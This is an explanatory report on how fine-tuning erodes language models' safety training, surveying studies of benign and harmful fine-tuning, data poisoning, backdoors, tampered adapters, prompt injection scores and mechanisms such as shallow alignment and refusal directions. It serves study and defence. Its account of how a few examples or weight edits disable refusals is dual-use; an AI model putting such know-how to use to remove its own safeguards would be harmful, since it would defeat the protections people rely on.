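# How fine-tuning introduces security weaknesses into language models, and why it is costly and hard to manage

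## What fine-tuning changes and what counts as a security weakness

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, which adjusts the weights to suit a task, domain or style. For example, a hospital may want discharge notes in its own format, or a software company may want an assistant that knows its product. The same weights also determine how the model responds to harmful requests and how closely it follows its developer's instructions. Fine-tuning can therefore disrupt the model's tendency to refuse such requests and follow those instructions, which makes it a security concern.

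### The stages and who controls them

A language model usually goes through four stages before anyone uses it. The first is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to continue text from an enormous collection. This produces a base model, which writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. The second stage is instruction and safety training, in which the developer shows the model requests with good answers, then teaches it which of several answers people prefer. The safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. The resulting model is often called an instruct model. The third stage, task fine-tuning, adapts that model to a particular job. The fourth is deployment, in which somebody connects the model to users, documents and tools.

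Control often changes hands between the second stage and the third. The first two stages need large budgets and are mostly carried out by the model's maker, but almost anyone can do the third. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual developers, as well as research institutions, can adapt a general model to a specialised task at fairly low cost. If the maker has published the weights, a downstream developer (an organisation that adapts and deploys somebody else's model) controls the whole training run. On a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data and sees outputs, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights.

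RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* charts pretraining, instruction training or fine-tuning, and evaluation as a single development phase, with arrows for moving back and forth among them. The weights are published, installed on a company's own machines or used in the cloud only after this phase. The chart fits a laboratory that does everything itself, but a downstream developer starts partway through, with weights that someone else has trained. The maker's safety evaluation applies to one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and the downstream developer's first training step changes those weights. RAND warns that vulnerabilities from the development phase can carry over into production, so someone has to evaluate the model again, and the maker, which is best equipped to do this, may no longer be involved.

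The starting model matters too. Li and colleagues treat the stage of an attack or defence separately from whether the model entering that stage is a base or instruct model, because the same method can work very differently on the two. A base model has little safety training to lose, and most of the problems in later sections concern models that had some before fine-tuning.

### What the training optimises

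The commonest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts x, each with a desired answer y, and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the sum runs over every token yₜ of every answer in the dataset (in practice developers take an average). The term p(…) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss is largest where the model assigns the desired answer a low probability. Training computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of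 steps.

The formula contains no measure of safety. If the dataset holds ten thousand insurance letters, L(θ) measures how well the model predicts those letters. Two sets of weights can have the same loss even if only one still refuses to write a phishing email, and a developer who watches just the loss curve cannot tell them apart.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Each update raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, so the model is also trained on what to avoid, which an ordinary supervised example shows only by leaving it out. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, a reward function scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning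 from human feedback. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They use both preference training and reinforcement learning to teach safety, but these methods teach it only as far as the comparisons or the reward cover it.

Li and colleagues count all of these as fine-tuning, including the training that first makes a model safe, because they all change the model's weights. Attacks that work only through the prompt or retrieved documents don't change the weights, so they fall outside this definition, although fine-tuning may well affect how often they succeed.

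### LoRA, or training a small addition

Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, because the training software must also store extra numbers for each weight it updates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that cost. It leaves an original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product goes on top:

W' = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter for this matrix has 131,072, about 0.8% of the original count. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with about 34 megabytes for the full matrix. A model contains many such matrices, and the developer chooses which ones get an adapter, so the share for a whole model varies.

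The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to how much behaviour can change, because the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can alter every entry of W. The low rank restricts the variety of the change. For an input x, the layer now computes Wx + B(Ax), where A reduces the input to 16 numbers and B uses them to build a correction from 16 fixed directions. If one of those directions matters for refusal, a small adapter is enough to affect whether the model refuses.

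With LoRA, a developer can merge BA into W permanently, or keep the adapter as a separate file and attach it when needed. Li and colleagues report that people commonly share both adapters and merged weights openly. Someone who attaches a downloaded adapter changes the model's behaviour without having seen the data that produced the change.

### Weakness, vulnerability and attack

Many standard terms in software security come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring software and hardware flaws that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw, arising from a weakness, that someone can exploit to harm the component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attack is an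 attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

If fine-tuning on help-desk transcripts makes a bank's model more likely to obey instructions in customers' emails, the model has a weakness. This may do little harm if the model only drafts replies for a clerk to read. If the same model, with identical weights, is connected to a tool that changes account details, the weakness becomes a vulnerability, which an attacker can exploit by sending an email. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue's entry on prompts to language models, calls the consequences "entirely contextual". They range from offensive output to an attacker's code running on the machine, if the product feeds the model's output to a code interpreter. Testing a fine-tuned model on its own can therefore reveal a weakness, but estimating the damage requires examining the rest of the system.

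A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent, and the attacker is usually the person typing it. A prompt injection is text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The text may come from the user, or from a web page or email that the model reads for an innocent user. An injected instruction such as "Forward this message" can be ordinary in itself and harmful only because an attacker gave it. A model that refuses every dangerous question in a test can therefore still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

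A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial test prompts on which the model does what it should not:

attack success rate = prompts on which the model misbehaves ÷ all such prompts tested

If a model complies with 60 of 200 harmful requests, the rate is 30%. That figure depends on which prompts are included and who decides what counts as misbehaviour. Usually a safety judge decides, which is a model or classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe. The rate is not simply the reverse of the refusal rate, since a model may neither refuse nor help, for instance by answering with nonsense. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, so MITRE advises repeating each test case several times.

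Refusing more often is not always an improvement. Li and colleagues use "drift" for a departure from the model's original safety policy after further fine-tuning, whether the model starts refusing harmless requests or stops refusing harmful ones.

### How the software catalogue handles training

CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to separate the user's input from the developer's directives. MITRE files it under command injection, an old class of flaws in which input meant as data runs as an instruction. Conventional software can usually mark where the data begin and end, but a language model receives both instructions and data as text and, according to MITRE, often cannot tell which instructions are malicious.

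MITRE's entry lists training as both a cause of the weakness and a mitigation. The weakness can arise from training that "does not account for potentially malicious inputs". The suggested mitigations include training examples that teach the model to disregard such inputs and, separately, fine-tuning the model to control and neutralise them. Fine-tuning moves the weights towards whatever behaviour the training data reinforce, and those data may or may not include attacks. The fact that a model was fine-tuned is therefore not evidence that it is safe or unsafe until someone has examined the data and tested the result.

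In the entry, MITRE gives high effectiveness ratings to input checks and to designs that mark user input as untrusted, and a moderate rating to prompts that clearly separate the user's text from the developer's. It gives no rating to the training and fine-tuning measures. It also asks for new testing whenever a product adopts a new model or "a model's weights are updated", which includes every fine-tune, even one meant as a repair.

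Two examples in CWE-1427 show that some defences depend on a model's weights and others don't. In the first, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue numbers supplied by a user, and an attacker adds an instruction to one of the fields. The fix is a line of ordinary code that rejects any input not formatted as a catalogue number, which works with any model. In the second, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and reveals it when asked. MITRE first suggests adding instructions never to reveal the token, then the sounder fix of keeping secrets out of the prompt. The added instructions work only if the model prioritises them over the user's request, which it learned to do in training. Later fine-tuning could weaken that behaviour and expose the token, even if the application's code stayed the same.

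In April 2026 MITRE added CWE-1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, to the catalogue as a view that groups 17 weaknesses. Thirteen are general software flaws that often occur in AI products, such as missing authorisation. The four specific to AI concern manipulated inputs to recognition systems, unchecked output, prompts that mix instructions with data, and badly chosen settings for generating text. The view has no entry for the loss of safety behaviour through further training, so a downstream developer whose model has stopped refusing harmful requests would have to file the problem under something else.

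In a note to the view, MITRE concedes that common attacks on AI products are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses that let them succeed, partly because research has concentrated on attacks. For example, CWE-1426, MITRE's entry on unchecked output from generative AI, describes prompt injection as an attack that works against many different weaknesses. In CWE-1427, MITRE warns that a jailbreak may have a root cause other than the one that entry covers. A high attack success rate after fine-tuning shows that an attack works, but not whether the model lost its safety training, never had much, or is part of an application that trusts its input too much. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

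The catalogue has since changed slightly. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 on 28 October, with AI-specific lifecycle phases for recording how a weakness enters, how to detect it and how to mitigate it. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), is a copy of CWE-1427 in the newer format. Its note on inadequate training is now listed under the phase "Training", but fine-tuning as a mitigation is still under "System Configuration", which is odd because fine-tuning rewrites part of the model. MITRE does not include CWE-1448 among the entries it changed for version 5.0, so the admission about attacks and weaknesses stands.

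### Can a trained behaviour be a software flaw?

By MITRE's definition, a behaviour learned in fine-tuning can count as a security weakness. According to the note to CWE-1448, the catalogue describes insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the data. A model that obeys a stranger's email is behaving insecurely, and the harm to the victim is the same even if no programmer wrote the rule.

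The fit is still awkward because a lost refusal can't be traced to a line of code that a programmer can change and retest, as a buffer overflow can. MITRE's glossary also separates properties that are simply wrong, such as code that permits a buffer overflow, from properties that vary in strength and may be insufficient for a given use. Refusal belongs in the second group. A rise in attack success rate from 2% to 6% might be tolerable in a drafting tool but unacceptable in an agent that handles payments, so no catalogue can set one threshold for everyone.

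It is more workable to locate the flaw in the product's dependence on the behaviour. MITRE defines "reliance" as a security-relevant assumption that some behaviour has a certain property, which can lead to weaknesses if nobody can guarantee that property. It applies a similar idea to AI in CWE-1426, which lists developers' overconfidence in input filters and model alignment as a way for weaknesses to enter. On this view, a downstream developer who fine-tunes a model and still assumes that it refuses as before has introduced a weakness that reviewers can name in an ordinary security review, even if nobody can find it in the weights.

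### Accident, inheritance and intent

Fine-tuning can introduce such a weakness by accident. In benign fine-tuning, a developer with no harmful aim trains on data with no harmful content, but the model can still become less safe. Li and colleagues report from their own experiments that purely benign samples can compromise the safety of instruct models. Their definition of a fine-tuning attack would not cover this case, because it requires somebody to manipulate the data, the weights, the adapter or the training interface. An attacker may still find the model easier to exploit later.

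A developer can also inherit a weakness by building in good faith on a starting model, dataset or adapter that already contains it. Someone else may have introduced it by accident or on purpose, and the developer generally cannot tell which from the file.

Some weaknesses are deliberate. Li and colleagues classify attackers by the access they have. Some can only add examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. Researchers most often assume this kind of access. Others can edit the weights directly, publish a tampered adapter for people to download, or upload data to a hosted fine-tuning service and observe the results. Attackers may want to weaken the model's safety in general, or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose.

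A single model can have weaknesses that are intentional, inherited and accidental. When a company installs an adapter that its publisher deliberately tampered with, the company inherits the weakness. If the company then fine-tunes the model further on its own harmless data, it may accidentally add another. A test that finds the model misbehaving will not by itself show whether the cause was the tampering, the inheritance or the company's own fine-tuning.

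## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's defences

Since 2023 researchers have measured how benign fine-tuning affects safety, first in general-purpose chat models and later in models for medicine, law and customer service. Some models lose most of their refusals after a short training run, while others become more cautious.

### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on data with no harmful purpose. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained through the company's hosted service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights. The training sets were Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images. Each run went through the data once.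 For Llama-2, the researchers used the officially recommended learning rate (the size of each training step) and batch size (the number of examples used in each step).

They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the harmfulness rate, the share of answers that scored 5.

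| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the number of fully harmful answers from about 18 to about 105 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 1 to about 53 for Llama-2. The system prompt was the same before and after each run, so it can't explain the difference. Deliberate attacks did far more damage, with 100 openly harmful training examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful answers to 91.8%. Still, a developer who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca to make it more helpful would have ended up with a model that fully answered nearly a third of the harmful requests in the test.

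The loss was uneven across the 11 categories. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were more vulnerable than the rest in both models and with all the benign datasets. A bank that looks only at the average could miss a larger loss in fraud, the category it probably cares about most.

### How much the training settings explain

Qi and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning settings for Llama-2. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the model less safe. More passes through the data did not necessarily reduce safety further, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful questions.

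*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss of safety often comes from poor training choices rather than an inherent trade-off between usefulness and safety. Choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of training steps more carefully reduced unsafe responses from a starting level of 16%. If this is right, a competent team could avoid some of the damage reported in published studies. The finding is more useful to developers who can run their own experiments than to customers of a hosted service such as the one Qi and colleagues used in 2023, where the only setting a customer could change was the number of passes through the training data.

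Even a small dataset of benign examples can weaken a model's defences. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on just 100 such examples, starting from models that complied with none of the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI, the public version of Qi and colleagues' benchmark. To test whether a few troublesome examples cause the damage, the experiment ranked training examples by gradient conflict, meaning how much the weight changes from training on an example oppose those that support safe behaviour. The 100 least conflicting examples did less harm than 100 random ones, but the attack success rate still exceeded 52% in every condition, so filtering out the worst examples would not have come close to preventing the damage.

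That experiment updated all the model's weights, but LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, can also change safety behaviour. According to *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, small amounts of LoRA training on harmless data significantly altered how much toxic text Gemma, Llama and Phi models produced.

### Medical and legal models

Alpaca and Dolly are general instruction sets, and a company that fine-tunes for a specialist job uses narrower data. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including medical and legal fine-tunes already in wide use. The makers of these deployed models may have changed several things at once, so the study also included controlled adaptations of open models alongside their starting models, which make it easier to attribute a difference to the fine-tuning.

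The researchers ran both general safety benchmarks and benchmarks specific to the field. They found large changes, and the same model frequently improved on one test and got worse on another. A legal model might, for instance, refuse more requests for weapons instructions but handle dangerous legal questions less safely. Khan and colleagues criticise governance that relies on evaluations of the starting model. Their finding also undermines the habit of relying on a single safety benchmark run after fine-tuning.

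*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts as controllers for a robot that attends to patients. It measures the violation rate, the share of responses that break safety requirements. Seven of the 14 medical models had a lower rate than their counterparts. On average the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but a difference at least this large would turn up about 45% of the time if medical fine-tuning had no overall effect (p = 0.451).

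The average change was near zero, but individual models changed in both directions. The UltraMedical models, which come from Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than their general counterparts, whereas Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The version of Google's MedGemma with 4 billion weights violated the requirements more often than its general counterpart, and the 27-billion version less often. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from the label "medical" about whether fine-tuning made a model more or less safe.

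*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a version fine-tuned on medical text that has the same architecture and number of weights. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, which included coping with contradictory information, keeping priorities stable under pressure and treating demographic groups fairly. Counting refusals would miss most of these failures, because a clinical model can give a dangerous answer to a proper question. The comparison isolates the effect of training better than the robot study does, but it covers only one medical fine-tune, so it doesn't show how common the result is.

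### The language of the training data

Developers often fine-tune a model to serve customers in another language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested how this affects safety by fine-tuning on the same content in different languages. They generated 1,000 harmless English question-and-answer pairs, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

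They then trained LoRA adapters on six small models, two each from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families. They trained every combination of model and language with three random seeds, for both one and three passes through the data. Including the original models and some extra runs at other settings, this came to 357 models. To test safety, the team used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, which they translated and had native speakers review. They tested each model in English and in the language of its fine-tuning. A higher score means the model complied with more harmful requests.

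The direction of the change depended on the model:

- Gemma-3-1B became much more compliant after fine-tuning in every language except Irish, and its compliance rate often doubled.
- Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whatever language it was trained in. In the training language itself, compliance rose for only about half the languages.
- Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant after fine-tuning in every language except Chinese. It also complied with fewer harmless requests, so the model may simply have deteriorated.

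Gemma-3-4B showed the sharpest rise in compliance with harmful requests. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language as before. English tests would have missed this, since the model's compliance in English generally fell after fine-tuning in other languages. In two-thirds of cases, compliance rose more when the researchers tested a model in its training language than in the all-English comparison.

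Changes in general ability did not predict changes in compliance either. Hawkins and colleagues ran a short version of MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge, on each model. Gemma-3-1B became more capable and more compliant, Llama-3.2-1B became less capable and more compliant, and other models became less compliant without losing ability. A developer therefore learns little about a fine-tuned model's safety by checking only that it still gives good answers.

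A gentler training setting might produce smaller changes. The team scaled the LoRA addition by a factor of 8, a strong setting that they chose so that the models would adapt quickly to a small dataset. They still found drift when they repeated some runs with a factor of 2, so the strong setting does not fully explain the drift.

### Customer messages and personal data

Support conversations are an obvious source of training data because companies already have them, but they are full of names, addresses and booking numbers. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages. They prepared three versions of the data: one without personal information, one with it, and one that kept it but swapped the two speakers' roles.

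On SORRY-Bench, the average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% before fine-tuning to single digits afterwards. This figure excludes weaker refusals, so the remaining answers were not all harmful, but the researchers describe a large shift towards harmful compliance. The shift was worst when the training data contained personal information, and those models also gave harmful answers that included personal details at double-digit rates. When asked philosophical questions, the fine-tuned models often returned to the subject of bookings, and those trained on personal data sometimes inserted a customer's details where they were irrelevant.

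Choudhari and Singh recommend removing personal information as a safety measure as well as a legal duty. Their results only partly support this, because fine-tuning weakened refusals even when the data were clean. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals. A company that removes personal information from its transcripts should still test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

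*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning does not always increase leakage. Fine-tuning consistently worsened leaks of personal data on a synthetic dataset, but it reduced total leakage on a small set of pathology reports. On those reports, the fine-tuned model produced fewer postcodes but more names. One possible explanation is that the model before fine-tuning can produce plausible postcodes from general patterns, whereas names are more likely to come from the reports themselves. A hospital could be worse off with more names leaked, even though total leakage fell.

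How much an outsider can extract also depends on their access to the model. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to recover details about a particular person in a small, private training set and can see the model's scores for possible next tokens. These scores reveal more than the finished text does. Many commercial chat products do not expose them, but anyone who downloads an open model can compute them.

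A model can also mishandle private information that it never saw in training. Contextual privacy means sharing information only where it is appropriate. For example, an assistant might share a diagnosis with a patient's doctor but not with the patient's employer. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on empathetic conversations and on customer-support data. The models' scores on PrivacyLens, which tests this judgement in AI agents, dropped by 19–20%. Their scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out plainly malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge held steady or improved, so they would have passed the standard checks. In contrast to the booking study, the AgentHarm result shows that fine-tuning on support data doesn't always make a model more willing to do harm.

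Even the style of the training text can weaken a model's defences. Mackey-Laws (2026) reported in *Researchers get AI 'drunk' to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots* that researchers led by the University of New South Wales fine-tuned models on drunken-sounding text and found them more likely to leak secrets and answer harmful questions.

### Prompt injection and guard models

*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) reported that fine-tuning raised the failure rate of Mistral 7B against prompt injection from 9.1% to 68.7%. The rates for three other open models with 8 or 9 billion weights rose from between 7.8% and 9.5% to between 63.2% and 72.0%. These increases are among the largest in the literature, but they need careful interpretation.

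The training dataset, CyberLLMInstruct, is not harmless in the way Alpaca is. It contains 54,928 instructions and answers about cyberattacks, of which 35% concern malware and 25% phishing and other kinds of deception. The answers describe attacks step by step, with pseudo-code instead of working code. A security company might use such material with good intentions, but the model is still trained on tens of thousands of examples of an assistant explaining attacks, so it is unsurprising that it refuses less afterwards.

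The "prompt injection" score also covers more than prompt injection. The team used garak, a testing tool from NVIDIA that sends a model fixed sets of hostile prompts. The score combines 5,425 tests: role-play jailbreaks, attempts to override the developer's instructions, and harmful text in disguised encodings. The 68.7% is the failure rate across all these tests, not the chance that an instruction hidden in an email would take over an assistant. Readers also can't tell from the combined score how much of the rise came from injection rather than jailbreaks.

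A similar problem affects the study's score for disclosing sensitive information, which rose from 16.7% to 58.9% for Mistral 7B. Most of the probes behind this score check whether a model can fill in or continue passages from the Guardian and the Harry Potter books, so they do not measure whether a fine-tuned model leaks its owner's customer records.

ElZemity and colleagues also rewrote the dataset, keeping the technical content but adding warnings, legal limits and defensive uses. When they trained the same starting models on this version, Mistral's prompt-injection failure rate was 6.3%, slightly lower than before training. The subject matter alone therefore did not cause the collapse, and the way the answers presented it made a large difference. However, Mistral's failure rate on misinformation tests still rose from 16.0% to 20.8%.

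Many products add a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks unsafe prompts or answers. It can catch some of what the main model no longer refuses, but it also has trained weights that fine-tuning can alter. If a bank fine-tunes its guard model to recognise questions about its products, the guard could become worse at detecting the harmful categories it learned earlier. The bank might notice only that the guard was blocking fewer messages and mistake this for an improvement. Researchers also use guard models to judge safety, and *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines how reliably they measure drift after multilingual fine-tuning.

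### Which datasets do the most damage

If some property of a dataset predicted how much fine-tuning would weaken a model's defences, developers could check for it before paying for a training run. The best-developed candidate is similarity. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how closely the fine-tuning examples resemble one another and how closely they resemble the data used earlier for safety training.

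For the first, they sorted Alpaca into 20 groups according to how Llama-2-7b-Chat represented the examples internally. Training the model on 100 examples from a group of mostly list requests raised its harmfulness score from 0% to 56.33%. The score was 40.67% after training on 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method selected for resembling harmful data, and 75% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. The pattern was the same for Dolly, with 68.67% for a closely matched group and 52.33% for the earlier method's selection. A narrow set of harmless requests did nearly as much damage as data written to cause harm. This is awkward for businesses, because a good task dataset is often narrow and repetitive.

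The second version required more work, since model makers rarely publish their safety data. Hsiung and colleagues therefore did their own safety training on a Llama-2 base model. They measured the similarity of two examples by the cosine of the angle between their internal representations a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. For each later task, the researchers prepared sets of 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples: those most similar to the task data, those least similar, and a random selection. They safety-trained a separate model on each set and then fine-tuned it on the task. Models whose safety data resembled the task data did worse, by up to 10.33 percentage points. The researchers argue that safety training on a narrow range of examples produces refusals that similar data can easily disturb.

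Ten points is a real difference, but it is the largest gap they found, and it is smaller than many of the changes from fine-tuning itself. Similarity may help a provider choose between two starting models for a given task, but it doesn't let a customer forecast the effect of fine-tuning, and customers usually can't calculate similarity without the maker's safety data. Other researchers are working at a finer scale. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), for example, scores individual training examples by how much they degrade safety.

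The multilingual experiments suggest that the dataset alone is not enough to predict how fine-tuning will affect a model. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned all six models on translations of the same 1,000 examples, and some became more compliant while others became less so. A checker that looked only at the dataset would have produced the same prediction for every model. A useful prediction must also account for the starting model and the training settings, and it may then be simpler to fine-tune the model and test the result.

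It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models. Most of the controlled experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, because researchers can train them cheaply and inspect them. The main exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long out of date. The multilingual study gives mixed evidence on whether size helps. Its models with 3 or 4 billion weights generally changed less than the smallest ones, but the fourfold rise in Portuguese came from one of the larger models.

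## Why a small update can undo safety training

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, about 25 weight updates on 100 harmless examples undid most of a model's safety training. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such rapid losses. Most agree that refusal depends on a small part of what the model computes, but they disagree about which part and how harmless training affects it.

### Safety in the first few tokens

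*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, which it calls shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose a base model responds to a harmful request with "Sure, here is" 60% of the time, and completes the harmful answer in 90% of those cases. It then gives the harmful answer 54% of the time. If training cuts the opening to 1%, the total falls below 1%, even though the model is still 90% likely to complete the answer once it has begun that way. The model looks safe in ordinary tests, but anything that makes the opening likely again also makes the harmful answer likely again.

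To look for this pattern, the researchers measured how much the next-token predictions of Llama-2 and Gemma chat models differed from those of their base versions at each position in harmful answers. The difference, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, was much larger at the first few positions than later. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. Starting the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had never had safety training.

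If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, harmful fine-tuning should change those tokens most, and limiting that change should preserve refusals. Both predictions held. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples changed the opening tokens most and raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. In a separate comparison, the rate was 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, but only 4.6% when the training objective strongly penalized changes to the first five tokens. When the training data was harmless dialogue summaries, the same penalty reduced the rate from 23.4% to 3.2%, and the model's summaries were almost as good.

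Later work suggests why safety training behaves this way. A base model can already continue a refusal that has been started, so safety training has little to correct after the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that gradient descent then mostly changes early predictions and leaves later ones close to the base model's. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive a stronger training signal. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks at vocabulary instead of position and identifies the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safe model and its base version.

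Safety training can be made deeper, however. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages increased the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by a factor of 2.7. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a change that persists through the model's reasoning and its final answer, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) moves most of the change to a stage where the model assesses the request before replying. Deeper training gives only partial protection against fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to return to refusing after a harmful opening, the model lost less safety in benign fine-tuning but remained vulnerable to training on harmful data.

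### A few directions and a few weights

A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. A direction in this space is a particular combination of those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and found in each a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga.

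If refusal depends on one direction in a model's activations, a small change to the weights could disable it. That would explain why so few updates are enough to undo safety training. However, Arditi and colleagues intervened on the models directly and did not test whether harmless fine-tuning disturbs this direction.

Explaining refusal by a single direction has also turned out to be too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability or enough information. Their directions differ but share a common core. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and found that a jailbroken model may still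 represent a request as harmful while answering it.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights responsible for refusal in Llama-2 chat models. They scored weights by their importance for safe answers, then excluded those that also mattered for general ability. Removing the remaining safety-critical weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% in the 7-billion-weight model. The model's average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

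Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing these weights would preserve safety during fine-tuning on examples from Alpaca. With 100 examples, the attack success rate was 94% whether they froze nothing or the top 48% of safety weights, and freezing 67% reduced it only to 89%. Freezing helped more with ten examples, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%. These rates count any answer without a standard refusal phrase, so they probably overstate the harm, but freezing clearly failed to prevent the loss of safety. Fine-tuning can apparently bypass the safety weights without changing them.

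### Harmful gradients from a few examples

According to the gradient-conflict account, a few unusual examples in benign data weaken safety training because their gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, push the model away from refusal. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) presents this as a hypothesis about outliers, examples that look harmless but lie outside the range that the safety-trained model handles well.

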